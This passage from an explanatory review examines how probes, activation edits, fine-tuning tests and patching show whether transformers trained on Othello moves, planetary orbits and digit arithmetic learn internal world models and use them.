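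The two trained models are less alike than the percentages make them look. On a 64-square board, 98.3% accuracy means about one wrong square, and 90.6% means about six. Even one wrong disc can make a legal move look illegal.

### Editing the board

To find out whether the synthetic model uses the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations so that the probe would report a different one. Suppose the probe reports a white disc on E6. The researchers set "black on E6" as the target and adjusted the activation vector x step by step:

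x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's loss for the new target and α is the step size. The weights of the probe and the network stay fixed. The researchers edited the vector at the latest move, starting in a middle layer, and repeated the edit in every later layer. In one of their examples, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc, presumably because it could still use the unedited vectors at earlier moves.

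Li and colleagues compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the model's N most likely moves. They counted an error for each illegal move included and each legal move left out. The model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. They repeated the test with boards that no legal game can reach, such as one where a disc has empty squares all round it. On these boards, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06, although the model could not have seen anything like them in training.

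This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the board state than the removal experiments provided for part of speech in BERT. Each edit implies exactly which moves should become legal or illegal, and an edit that disturbed only correlated information would be unlikely to produce the right set of moves a thousand times. The researchers also chose each edit to change the probe's answer, without reference to the model's output, so the method did not build in the change of moves. The result supports calling the board state "naturally learned" in the sense that it is part of the network's own computation.

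Li and colleagues then edited each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the model's most probable move fell. In the synthetic model, the squares with large effects were almost always those that made the move legal. In the championship model, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect, because good players consider more of the board than the rules require.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

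Li and colleagues concluded from the linear probe's failure that the board representation was "nonlinear in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, overturned this conclusion by studying the same synthetic model with different labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer. With the labels "black" and "white", a linear probe reached 75.0% and a nonlinear probe 98.7%.

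The labels matter because a disc's colour depends on two facts, its owner and whose turn it is:

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | black |
| Black | yours | white |
| White | mine | white |
| White | yours | black |

A linear probe can't combine the two facts in this way, for the same reason that it can't detect whether exactly one of two activations is 1. About half the squares on an average board are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colours at random would score about 75%. The linear probe for black and white scored the same. If it were trained only on positions with black to move, "black" would always mean the same as "mine", and it should do as well as the linear probe for "mine" and "yours".

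*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost identical accuracies for linear "mine" and "yours" probes, from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last. It points out that the new labels suit the rules of the game. To decide whether a move is legal, a player needs to know who owns each disc but not its colour.

The original verdict therefore depended partly on how the researchers described the board. The linear probe's failure showed only that the activations did not represent colour linearly. The nonlinear probe did recover colour, but it probably did some of the computation itself, by combining ownership with the turn. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert colour labels into ownership labels and back, so the two descriptions contain the same information, and high accuracy alone can't show which is closer to the network's own.

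Other evidence favours "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. They could also edit the board by adding a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations in each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 without an edit. Erasing a disc left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method and 2.73 without an edit.

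Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and doubt that there is always one natural description. They imagine a model of physics in which a neuron's value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance appears in Newton's law of gravity. "Natural" here means convenient for the computation. Whether training produced the representation is a separate question.

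A good baseline also depends on the labels. Nanda and colleagues' probe on an untrained network scored 34% to 37%, worse than always answering "empty", so it is not a useful comparison. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) instead trained classifiers on a summary of the moves that included which player placed each disc but left out all the changes of colour. These classifiers reached 80% for black and white, so the linear probe's 74% in this test is no evidence that the network tracks those changes. For "mine" and "yours", the classifiers reached 81% and the linear probe 99%, which Garg puts at 92% of the possible improvement over the baseline. A nonlinear probe for black and white achieved 45% of the possible improvement over Garg's classifiers, though Li and colleagues' more accurate probe would have done much better.

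### How the model builds the board, and when it does without it

Because the representation is linear, Nanda and colleagues could trace parts of it to particular components. A square outside the centre is empty until someone plays there, so the network can find the empty squares from the list of moves alone. In the first layer, attention heads copy information about each move to later positions. Their output points roughly opposite to the probe's direction for "empty", with an average cosine similarity of −0.86, where −1 means exactly opposite. The probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before these heads acted and 98.9% afterwards.

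The activations also record which discs the latest move turned over. When the researchers subtracted the "turned over" direction for one of these discs from the activations, the model's predictions moved towards the moves that would be legal if the disc had kept its old colour. The average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. This edit is less effective than changing the disc's owner directly, but it shows that the model also uses information about how the board has just changed.

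The board doesn't explain every prediction. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes arrives at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probe first reads the whole board correctly, and this happens more often towards the end. Nanda and colleagues found the same pattern when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares needed to make the moves legal. Towards the end of the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the board still worked in the second half of the game, leaving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. The model therefore seems to use the board alongside some other method.

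The model also becomes less reliable as the board fills up. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability the synthetic model gives to illegal moves rose during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58. The error rate of 0.01% is consistent with this because it counts only the move to which the model gives the highest probability.

Cao and colleagues also compared a trained probe with a measure that uses no labels. Linear probes accurately separated legal from illegal moves. They also distinguished between illegal moves onto occupied squares, those that trapped nothing and those that would have been legal for the opponent. The measure without labels tracks how far the activation vector shifts from one turn to the next, and how that distance changes around a suspect move. It ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with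 50% for guessing. Illegal moves therefore have a weak effect on the activations that is detectable without a probe, but the researchers have not tested whether this effect influences the output.

### Different routes to the same board

*MetaOthello* (2026), which trains models on several versions of the game's rules, uses "world model" to mean an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state behind the data. An accurate probe for the board is enough to meet this definition. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a different standard that concerns only the model's output. Under this standard, a model recovers the rules of a game if, after any sequence of moves, it accepts exactly the continuations that are legal from the resulting board.

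A low rate of illegal moves doesn't guarantee this. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 each. A model that ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of one seventh will suggest a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full. A researcher can expose such a model only by looking at continuations long enough for the differences between two boards to affect which moves are legal.

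Their compression test uses two sequences of moves that reach the same Othello board. The researchers let the model continue the first sequence to the end of the game 30 times, using only moves to which it gives a probability above 1%. They then check whether the model also gives each of those moves a probability above 1% after the second sequence. The model fails for that pair if even one move does not meet this threshold.

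The distinction test takes move sequences that reach different boards, A and B, and finds the shortest continuations that are legal from A but not from B. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after A and rejects after B. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct.

| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
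| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic model, whose board Li and Nanda edited, passes almost perfectly. The championship model fails, although a nonlinear probe reads about 90% of its squares correctly. This failure is not evidence against the board in the synthetic model. The untrained model's scores show that the synthetic model acquired its consistency through training.

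A second test replaced some of the models' moves with other legal ones. With no replacements, both models always completed legal games. When the researchers replaced 1% of moves at random, the championship model completed 66% of games without an illegal move, and at 10%, it completed 5%. The synthetic model completed at least 97% of games legally, even when they replaced half the moves. It still completed at least 96% when each replacement was the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability.

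Both tests are demanding for the championship model. It learned to predict strong players' moves, and the order of earlier moves may contain information about the players. It could therefore reasonably give a poor but legal move a probability of 2% after one sequence and 0.5% after another that leads to the same board, which would count as a failure of compression. This objection applies less to the replacement test, but there a single illegal move makes the whole game count as a failure. At Li and colleagues' error rate of 5.17% per move, only about 4% of 60-move games would be free of errors if the errors were independent. The championship model's board is certainly less reliable than the synthetic model's, but a score of zero doesn't mean that it has no board.

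The compression test rarely starts from a crowded board, where the synthetic model is least reliable, although its continuations run to the end of the game. Vafa and colleagues found pairs of sequences by simulating 1,000 random games and choosing boards that occurred in at least two of them. Random games soon diverge, so most of these boards must come from early in the game.

### Three parts of the training signal

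At each position, the training objective scores the model only on the next move. Many discs don't affect which moves are legal next, so it is not obvious why the model should represent them. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why it does by tracing which parts of the training signal produced the representation.

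Training changes the weights according to the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights. Consider the activation vector at one layer after move 20. The gradient can affect how the network computes this vector in three ways:

- The direct part comes from the prediction of move 21, in so far as it depends on this vector.
- The pre-cached part comes from the predictions of later moves. Attention heads at later positions can read the vector, so training can reward the network for storing something there that becomes useful only at move 30.
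- The shared part comes from all computation that bypasses this vector. The network applies the same weights at every position, so weights that learn to track a disc where it matters will also track it where it doesn't.

To separate the parts, Rofin and colleagues calculate each gradient twice, once normally and once while treating the chosen vector as a constant. Let Lⱼ be the loss for the prediction made at position j, and let an asterisk mark the calculation with the vector at position i held constant. Then

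direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢ*

pre-cached = Σ (∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼ*), over all later positions j

shared = Σ ∇Lⱼ*, over all positions j

The starred terms cancel when the three parts are added, which leaves the whole gradient.

The next step is to measure how much each part contributes to a particular feature, such as the owner of the disc on D4. Rofin and colleagues define a feature as a direction w, so its value for an activation vector r is w·r. They compare its value during training with its value in the finished network:

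R = ½ (w·r − w·r_final)²

The influence of a part G of the gradient is ∇R · G. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a positive influence means this part brings the feature closer to its final value. Suppose a network has a single weight, which equals the feature, and the weight is now 1 and will end at 3. Then R is 2 and its derivative is −2. A direct gradient of −0.5 has an influence of 1, because it pushes the weight up towards 3. A pre-cached gradient of 0.1 has an influence of −0.2, because it pushes the weight down. Each part's total contribution is the sum of its influences over all training steps. The researchers used an optimiser that rescales its steps, so they divided each rescaled step into the same three parts.

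These ideas were first tested on two artificial tasks. In Majority, a sequence begins with ten random tokens and continues with copies of the most frequent one. The most frequent token so far doesn't help predict the first ten tokens, which are random, but it is essential for predicting the rest. In Conditioned Majority, the second half repeats the token that most often followed "A", so the network needs to record at each position whether the previous token was "A".

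Rofin and colleagues then trained networks with parts of the signal missing. They removed pre-caching by blocking all gradients from later losses to earlier activations, and removed sharing by using separate weights for the first ten positions and the rest. Probes decoded the temporarily useless features least reliably in networks that lacked both, and restoring either made the features easier to decode. Networks without pre-caching predicted the first token of the second half of Conditioned Majority correctly only 76% of the time, compared with 99% or more for networks with it. All the networks learned Majority, which requires less cooperation between layers.

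### Discs that matter for the next move

Rofin and colleagues trained a smaller, six-layer transformer on about 5 million random Othello games. They classed a disc as useful if changing its owner would change the set of legal next moves, and as useless otherwise. They left out empty squares. In every layer, linear probes decoded useful discs more accurately than useless ones, and the gap grew in later layers.

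The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the total influence of each part of the gradient.

| Part of the gradient | Useful discs | Useless discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct part helps the network represent useful discs but has no clear effect on useless ones, since its interval for them includes zero. The shared and pre-cached parts both have a positive influence on useless discs, about 6.4 and 1.8 judging by the midpoints of their intervals. Most of the representation of useless discs therefore comes from weights that learned to track discs where doing so was useful. The combined influence is about twice as large for useful discs as for useless ones, and the two combined intervals don't overlap.

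A network trained without pre-caching represented the board much less accurately. This suggests that pre-caching matters more than its small interval implies, but the network was also worse at predicting moves and its training was unstable, so the lower accuracy may not be due to the lack of pre-caching alone.

These results support the claim that the model's representation of the board arose naturally from the original training objective, and they explain how. They also explain why the representation is real but fragile. Part of the training signal rewards the model for representing discs that don't affect the next move, but this part is weaker, so two boards that differ only in such discs should be harder to tell apart from the activations. Rofin and colleagues connect this with a later fine-tuning test, in which an Othello model tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves alike.

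Rofin and colleagues also cite the 2024 tests as evidence of fragility, but the model trained on random games, as theirs was, passed those tests. The two findings are compatible because a transformer can use the whole list of moves at every turn. If it represents a disc poorly after move 20, it can still work out the disc's owner at move 30, when the disc matters. The weaker training signal for useless discs doesn't by itself explain why the championship model failed, because they didn't study a model trained on human games.

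The experiment was also small, covering 16 central squares at every fourth move. The researchers trained only one network, so the intervals don't reflect how much the results would vary between training runs. The influences varied considerably with the position in the game, and Rofin and colleagues say that more experiments are needed for firm conclusions about this pattern.

Their measure combines two approaches that the earlier cases used separately. It calculates influence from gradients, but it needs a trained probe to supply the direction w. The researchers first trained the network, then trained probes on it with labels for the board, then retrained the network from the same starting weights with the games in the same order to measure how each training step affected the directions the probes had found. If a probe has found the wrong direction, the measure will still correctly explain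 the origin of the wrong feature. The measure also can't show that the finished network uses the feature. The evidence for that is still the edits by Li, Nanda and their colleagues.

Rofin and colleagues applied the same method to small language models trained on children's stories. The direct part had a much larger influence than the pre-cached part on parts of speech and types of dependency link, and probes decoded these grammatical features about equally well whether or not the models had trained with pre-caching. These models predict the next word and are far smaller than BERT, but the result fits the idea that grammar emerges because it helps with the immediate prediction. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that recorded a word's position in the story, at least in the middle layers.

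## Laws of motion in a model trained on orbits

It is possible to predict a planet's path without knowing what causes it. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also explains tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses do not.

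In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics. They relied on the model's behaviour, giving it new tasks and examining how it generalised, whereas the evidence for the Othello board came mainly from activations.

### A model that predicts orbits

The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems with one to ten planets each. Each sequence lists the planets' x and y coordinates at intervals of a week or six months, but no masses, velocities or forces. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position.

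The model's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position, though a baseline that repeats the last position already explains about 99.8%. For predictions one step ahead, the model's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the baseline's. At 100 steps ahead, it was still roughly 1,000 times smaller.

The researchers simulated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time, and ignored the planets' pull on each other. Every orbit in the training data is therefore an exact ellipse, and a model could predict all of them without computing a force.

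### The fine-tuning test

Vafa and colleagues call their method an "inductive bias probe". An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. "Fine-tuning test" is a better name because, unlike the probes in earlier cases, the method fine-tunes the model itself (trains the finished network further on new data) and uses only its outputs.

The test begins with a proposed state, meaning the facts that determine what can happen next. In the simplest example, an agent moves along a line of five squares, and the state is its current square. If it starts on square 1, the moves "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both leave it on square 2.

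The researchers randomly label 100 sequences 0 or 1, giving sequences with the same state the same label. They fine-tune the model on these examples and record its predictions for other sequences. They repeat this from the original model with new labels, for 100 datasets in all. If the model generalises from the agent's position, it should make the same prediction for any two sequences that end on the same square.

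Two scores summarise the results:

respecting state = share of same-state pairs that receive the same prediction

distinguishing states = 1 − share of different-state pairs that receive the same prediction

The researchers rescale both scores so that 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 means perfect. Both are needed because a model that always answers 0 respects the state perfectly but doesn't distinguish between states, while a model that answers at random does the opposite.

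For orbits, the state consists of the bodies' masses and their relative positions and velocities. Each dataset contained one point from each of 100 orbits, labelled with a random linear combination of these quantities. The researchers compared the fine-tuned transformer with an "oracle", a small model that received the true state. They checked whether the transformer's predictions for two points were far apart whenever the oracle's were. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones. A second transformer, trained on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, also did poorly, even when its fine-tuning data included two labelled points from every test orbit.

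### Five formulas for gravity

The researchers next fine-tuned the original transformer to predict the force on each planet in our solar system. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits, and the transformer predicted the force at the remaining points poorly. An oracle that looked up the two most similar known states did well.

They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five random samples of 1,000 predictions, which they called galaxies.

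| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't even include distance. From the oracle's predictions, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

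Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned model, which computes a single function. More likely, the model's predictions follow no short formula, so the search fits different incidental patterns in each sample.

The comparison also favours the oracle, which received the masses directly, while the transformer had to infer their effect from two labelled points per test system. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit round a much heavier sun, so a list of positions doesn't reveal it. The solar-system experiment avoids this problem because the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. Its poor result is therefore better evidence than the strange formulas.

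A smaller experiment tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading language models of 2025, without fine-tuning them. The researchers gave each model 450 positions from a simulated orbit and the strength of the force at ten of them, but didn't say that these ten numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other positions were poor. Newton's law must have appeared many times in the models' training text, so a model can have learned a law and still fail to apply it to an unlabelled column of numbers.

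### The same test on Othello

Vafa and colleagues also applied the test to the agent on a line and to Othello, using five types of network, three of which are in the table. An RNN is a simple recurrent network, which carries a summary of the sequence forward, and Mamba-2 is a more recent design that does the same. The untrained networks received only the fine-tuning.

| Network | Line: respects state | Line: distinguishes states | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes states |
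|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, untrained | 0.346 | 0.749 | 0.228 | 0.990 |
| RNN, trained | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.244 | 0.785 | 0.468 | 0.896 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

The trained transformer's top prediction in Othello was a legal move 99.9% of the time. Yet it was no better than an untrained transformer at treating move sequences that lead to the same board alike, and it was worse at distinguishing between different boards.

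The network mostly confused boards that allow the same next moves. Its score for distinguishing boards was 0.458 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.625 when they differed, and the other four networks showed the same pattern. In a related experiment, the researchers fine-tuned networks to write out the whole board. Even when the written board was wrong, its legal moves were often exactly the right ones.

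The network could still represent the board despite these results. Edits to the activations of a similar transformer had already shown that the transformer uses the board to choose legal moves. The random labels also make the test hard. Even a classifier given the true squares might give two boards the same label because they differ by only one disc, which would lower its score for distinguishing states.

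Another experiment in the same paper had more favourable results. The researchers fine-tuned the networks to answer real questions about the board, such as whether it holds more black or white discs. On that question, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. Training on moves improved all five networks on all three questions, so it gave them something useful for new tasks that depend on the board.

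The paper claims that networks with better scores on the fine-tuning test also did better on these questions, but it reports the correlations without their signs. When recalculated from the published scores for all ten networks, the correlations for accuracy have the same sizes, between about 0.48 and 0.96, but are negative. Networks with better combined scores on the test tended to do worse on the questions, so the comparison doesn't support the claim. The untrained RNN has a large effect on this result because its almost random answers distinguish boards nearly perfectly.

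### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it measures

Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so it might overwrite the knowledge it is meant to reveal. To test this, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026). They froze a trained transformer, trained a linear probe to predict the force from its activations, and compared the probe with fine-tuned versions of the network on 50 sets of systems outside the training range.

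| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on frozen activations | 0.91 |
| Nonlinear probe on frozen activations | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning also changed the deeper layers' activations so much that they no longer resembled the originals. The neurons whose weights changed most became less correlated with the planet's speed and its distance from the sun, though not with mass.

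This is good evidence that force is decodable before fine-tuning and that fine-tuning can make it harder to find, but weaker evidence that overwriting explains the original result. Internò and colleagues list a fine-tuning learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, of 0.001. The original study tried rates up to 0.0005 for its solar-system forces and chose 0.0002, so the replication probably changed the network more. The probe also seems to have learned from varied solar systems, whereas every system in the fine-tuning data had a sun of the same mass. In the original Othello experiments, the transformer's scores were similar after 10 and 500 steps of fine-tuning, which suggests that gradual overwriting isn't the main cause there.

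The probe's result has limits too. Internò and colleagues say they recovered the inverse-square law by symbolic regression, but their best formula is 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term. Their simplest formula, 1/(1/r + 1.16), makes the force grow with distance. On the real solar system, the correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and the predicted strength of the force was off by about 70% for Uranus.

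The paper reports no results for a network with random weights. The raw positions are a poor substitute for that baseline, because force is a nonlinear function of position and even a random network could supply useful nonlinear combinations of the positions. The paper also doesn't test whether the network uses the force.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In the same paper, a network trained on simulated supernovae predicted them badly, and a probe for their internal energy reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Fine-tuning the whole network raised this to 0.71, presumably because the network learned the quantity during fine-tuning.

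Knowledge can also survive fine-tuning without affecting how the network generalises, depending on the fine-tuning task. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities, identified only by code numbers. The network trained on all seven developed a map of the world in its activations. Park then fine-tuned it to add 100 invented cities, using one kind of question at a time. The network could use the new cities in the other tasks after fine-tuning on questions about angles, but not after fine-tuning on questions about distances.

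### Bins, context and ellipses

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit model's design prevented it from learning Newton's law. The first obstacle is the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts with a random vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions are initially no more alike than those for distant ones, and the network has to learn the geometry of space from data. In the released model, a linear probe on these vectors explained only 86% of the variation in each coordinate, and a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds.

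In smaller experiments on one-dimensional waves, the unexplained share followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins makes the map about 2.5 times worse, and doubling the data makes it about 2.2 times better.

The poor map could plausibly make the force law harder to learn, since the force depends on distance. But the model predicts positions very accurately, so it must recover the geometry in some form, perhaps nonlinearly or in later layers.

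Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on exact coordinates instead of bins. They added noise to the inputs during training, because small errors otherwise grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They also varied how many past positions the network could see. For short time steps, two are enough to apply Newton's mechanics:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

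The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last bends the path towards the sun. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

Results from linear probes were consistent with this. In networks with a context of two positions, the probes explained 99.9% of the variation in force and about 90% of the variation in the ellipse's dimensions and orientation. With 100 positions, they explained about 90% for force and 99.8% for the ellipse. The networks with longer contexts also predicted more accurately, so the training objective favoured the ellipse.

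Liu and colleagues call the two networks Newtonian and Keplerian, but probes can decode both kinds of information from both networks and don't show which kind either network uses. The sun's pull was also the same in every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's current position, which was part of the input. The researchers didn't repeat the fine-tuning test on the network with two positions, although that would have shown whether it generalises according to Newton's laws.

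### Absent, or not what the model generalises from

Liu and colleagues say the original study found no gravitational force in the transformer's internal representations. The fine-tuning test can't show this, because it measures only outputs. It does show that the transformer, after fine-tuning on a few examples, did not generalise from the Newtonian state. Whether or not the activations contain the force, this result matters to anyone who hopes that a model trained on scientific data will apply the underlying law to new problems.

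The evidence does not justify saying that the model naturally learned Newton's law. Researchers could decode force from a similar model, but a model can represent force without having the law, which relates force to mass and distance in every system. The model more likely bases its predictions on ellipses, given how the researchers generated the data, but nobody has tested either explanation by intervention. A researcher could change the decoded force in the activations and check whether the next predicted position shifts by the amount Newton's law requires, then do the same with the decoded ellipse.

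Different training data could also help distinguish between the two explanations. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, including chaotic motion, where continuing an ellipse fails to predict the path but Newton's law still holds. Three stars of similar mass orbiting each other are one example.

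## Intermediate results in networks that calculate

Researchers could not tell whether the orbit model used a force or an ellipse, because both fit its training data and nobody had intervened on either. Arithmetic is easier to study because a formula specifies every intermediate result exactly, so researchers can probe for each one, replace it inside the network and calculate what the new answer should be.

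Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, a preprint, trained transformers to find one digit of a number. The network receives a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30 and a position D, counted from 0 at the right. It must give the digit of N at that position in base B, which is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The half-brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after division by B. If N = 157, B = 10 and D = 1, then N / B^D is 157 / 10 = 15.7, which rounds down to 15. Dividing 15 by 10 leaves a remainder of 5, the tens digit of 157. In base 10 the network could copy this digit from its input, but in other bases it usually has to calculate the digit. In base 16, for example, 157 has the digits 9 and 13.

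Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer networks from different random starting weights. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base absent from the training data.

### Probes for the steps of the formula

The test prompts list N, B and D in that order, with one token per digit, and end with a marker after which the network writes its answer. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The token for D comes after N and B, so the network could compute the quotient there and pass it to the output positions.

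Linear probes made this look likely. They predicted B^D and both versions of the quotient most accurately at D's token, in early layers, and the answer most accurately at an output position in the last layer. Because the probes predict numbers, the table gives the share of the variation they explain, where 1 is perfect. The last column corrects this score in the same way as for image patches, using the untrained network as the baseline. It covers the layer where Darade and Thorat report the gain from training.

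| Quantity | Value in the example | Best probe | Regression on N, B and D alone | Share of possible improvement from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | 10 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 98% |
| N / B^D | 15.7 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 33% |
| The same, rounded down | 15 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Answer | 5 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 89% |

A linear regression on the three input numbers does much worse than the probes, so the activations make the quantities easier to extract. But training contributes little to this for the quotient. The largest gain from training at D's token was 33%, at layer 6, so at layer 2, where the trained network scored 0.96, the untrained network must have scored about 0.94. A probe can evidently estimate the quotient well from random mixtures of N, B and D.

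The perfect score for B^D also calls for some caution, because a probe with 385 parameters could have memorised many of the values. The probe data included only ten bases, which allow at most about 60 combinations of B and D, and the same combinations appeared in the training and test data. Darade and Thorat report no control task that would measure such memorisation.

### Patching the route to the answer

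In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise choosing two prompts that differ in one respect and patching one component at a time. The prompts determine which components the experiment can find. Patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence finds those that deal with the language. Neither experiment detects components that treat its two prompts alike.

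Darade and Thorat first located the important layers by stopping the output positions from reading D's token. Blocking this in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, but blocking it in layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35.06%. The network therefore depends mainly on what the output positions read from that token in the early layers. This result alone doesn't rule out that they read the quotient, which probes could already decode in those layers.

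In the more specific patching experiment, the researchers chose three donor prompts for each original prompt, one differing only in N, one only in B and one only in D. They ran the original prompt, but in every layer they made the output positions read D's token from the donor's run. Everything else stayed the same, so the output positions could still read the original N and B. The donors in the table are invented examples for the original prompt N = 157, B = 10, D = 1.

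| Donor differs in | Example of a donor | Donor's answer | Network keeps the original answer | Network gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | N = 283, B = 10, D = 1 | 8 | 100% | 0% |
| B | N = 157, B = 12, D = 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| D | N = 157, B = 10, D = 0 | 7 | 0% | 99.84% |

Only the donor's value of D affects the answer. The answer stays 5 with the donor that has N = 283. If the output positions took the quotient from D's token, this donor would replace the quotient 15 with 28 and change the answer to 8. The answer also stays 5 with the donor that has B = 12. If the output positions took B^D from D's token, this donor would replace 10 with 12, which would give a quotient of 13 and an answer of 3.

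The researchers also searched for a small set of attention routes sufficient for the task. The resulting networks kept about a fifth of the possible routes and still answered 93.40% of the test questions correctly. N, B and D reached the output positions separately in the routes that all three networks shared. D's token no longer received any information about N or B, so it could not have contained the quotient.

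Darade and Thorat conclude that the network does not form its answer from the quotient at D's token. The evidence is strong, because the donors altered exactly the quantities that the probes had decoded and the answers didn't change.

### Where else the quotient could be

The network could still calculate the quotient at the output positions, where N, B and D all arrive. Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens there, and they say the computation may still be structured and arithmetic. To find out, a researcher could look for the quotient at those positions, replace 15 with 28 and check whether the answer becomes 8.

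Another formula also gives the right digit. A network could take the remainder of N after division by B^(D+1), then divide by B^D and round down. In the example, 157 leaves a remainder of 57 after division by 100, and 57 / 10 rounds down to 5. This method finds the digit without computing 15. Probes for the steps of one formula cannot rule out another, and the network may use neither.

The training data favored methods that did not rely on D's token. Darade and Thorat shuffled the order of N, B and D during training, so D came last in only two of the six orders. In the other four, at least one of the other numbers came after D, so D's token had no access to it and could not have held the quotient. The output positions always came last, so combining the numbers there worked for every order. A network trained only on prompts with D at the end might use the route that the probes suggested.

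The trained network makes the quotient slightly easier to decode at D's token, though it apparently has no use for it there. Darade and Thorat suggest that this happens because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so weights that help to combine N, B and D at the output positions also act on D's token. Rofin and colleagues found evidence of the same effect in Othello, where most of the representation of temporarily useless discs came from shared weights.

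### The same gap in other networks

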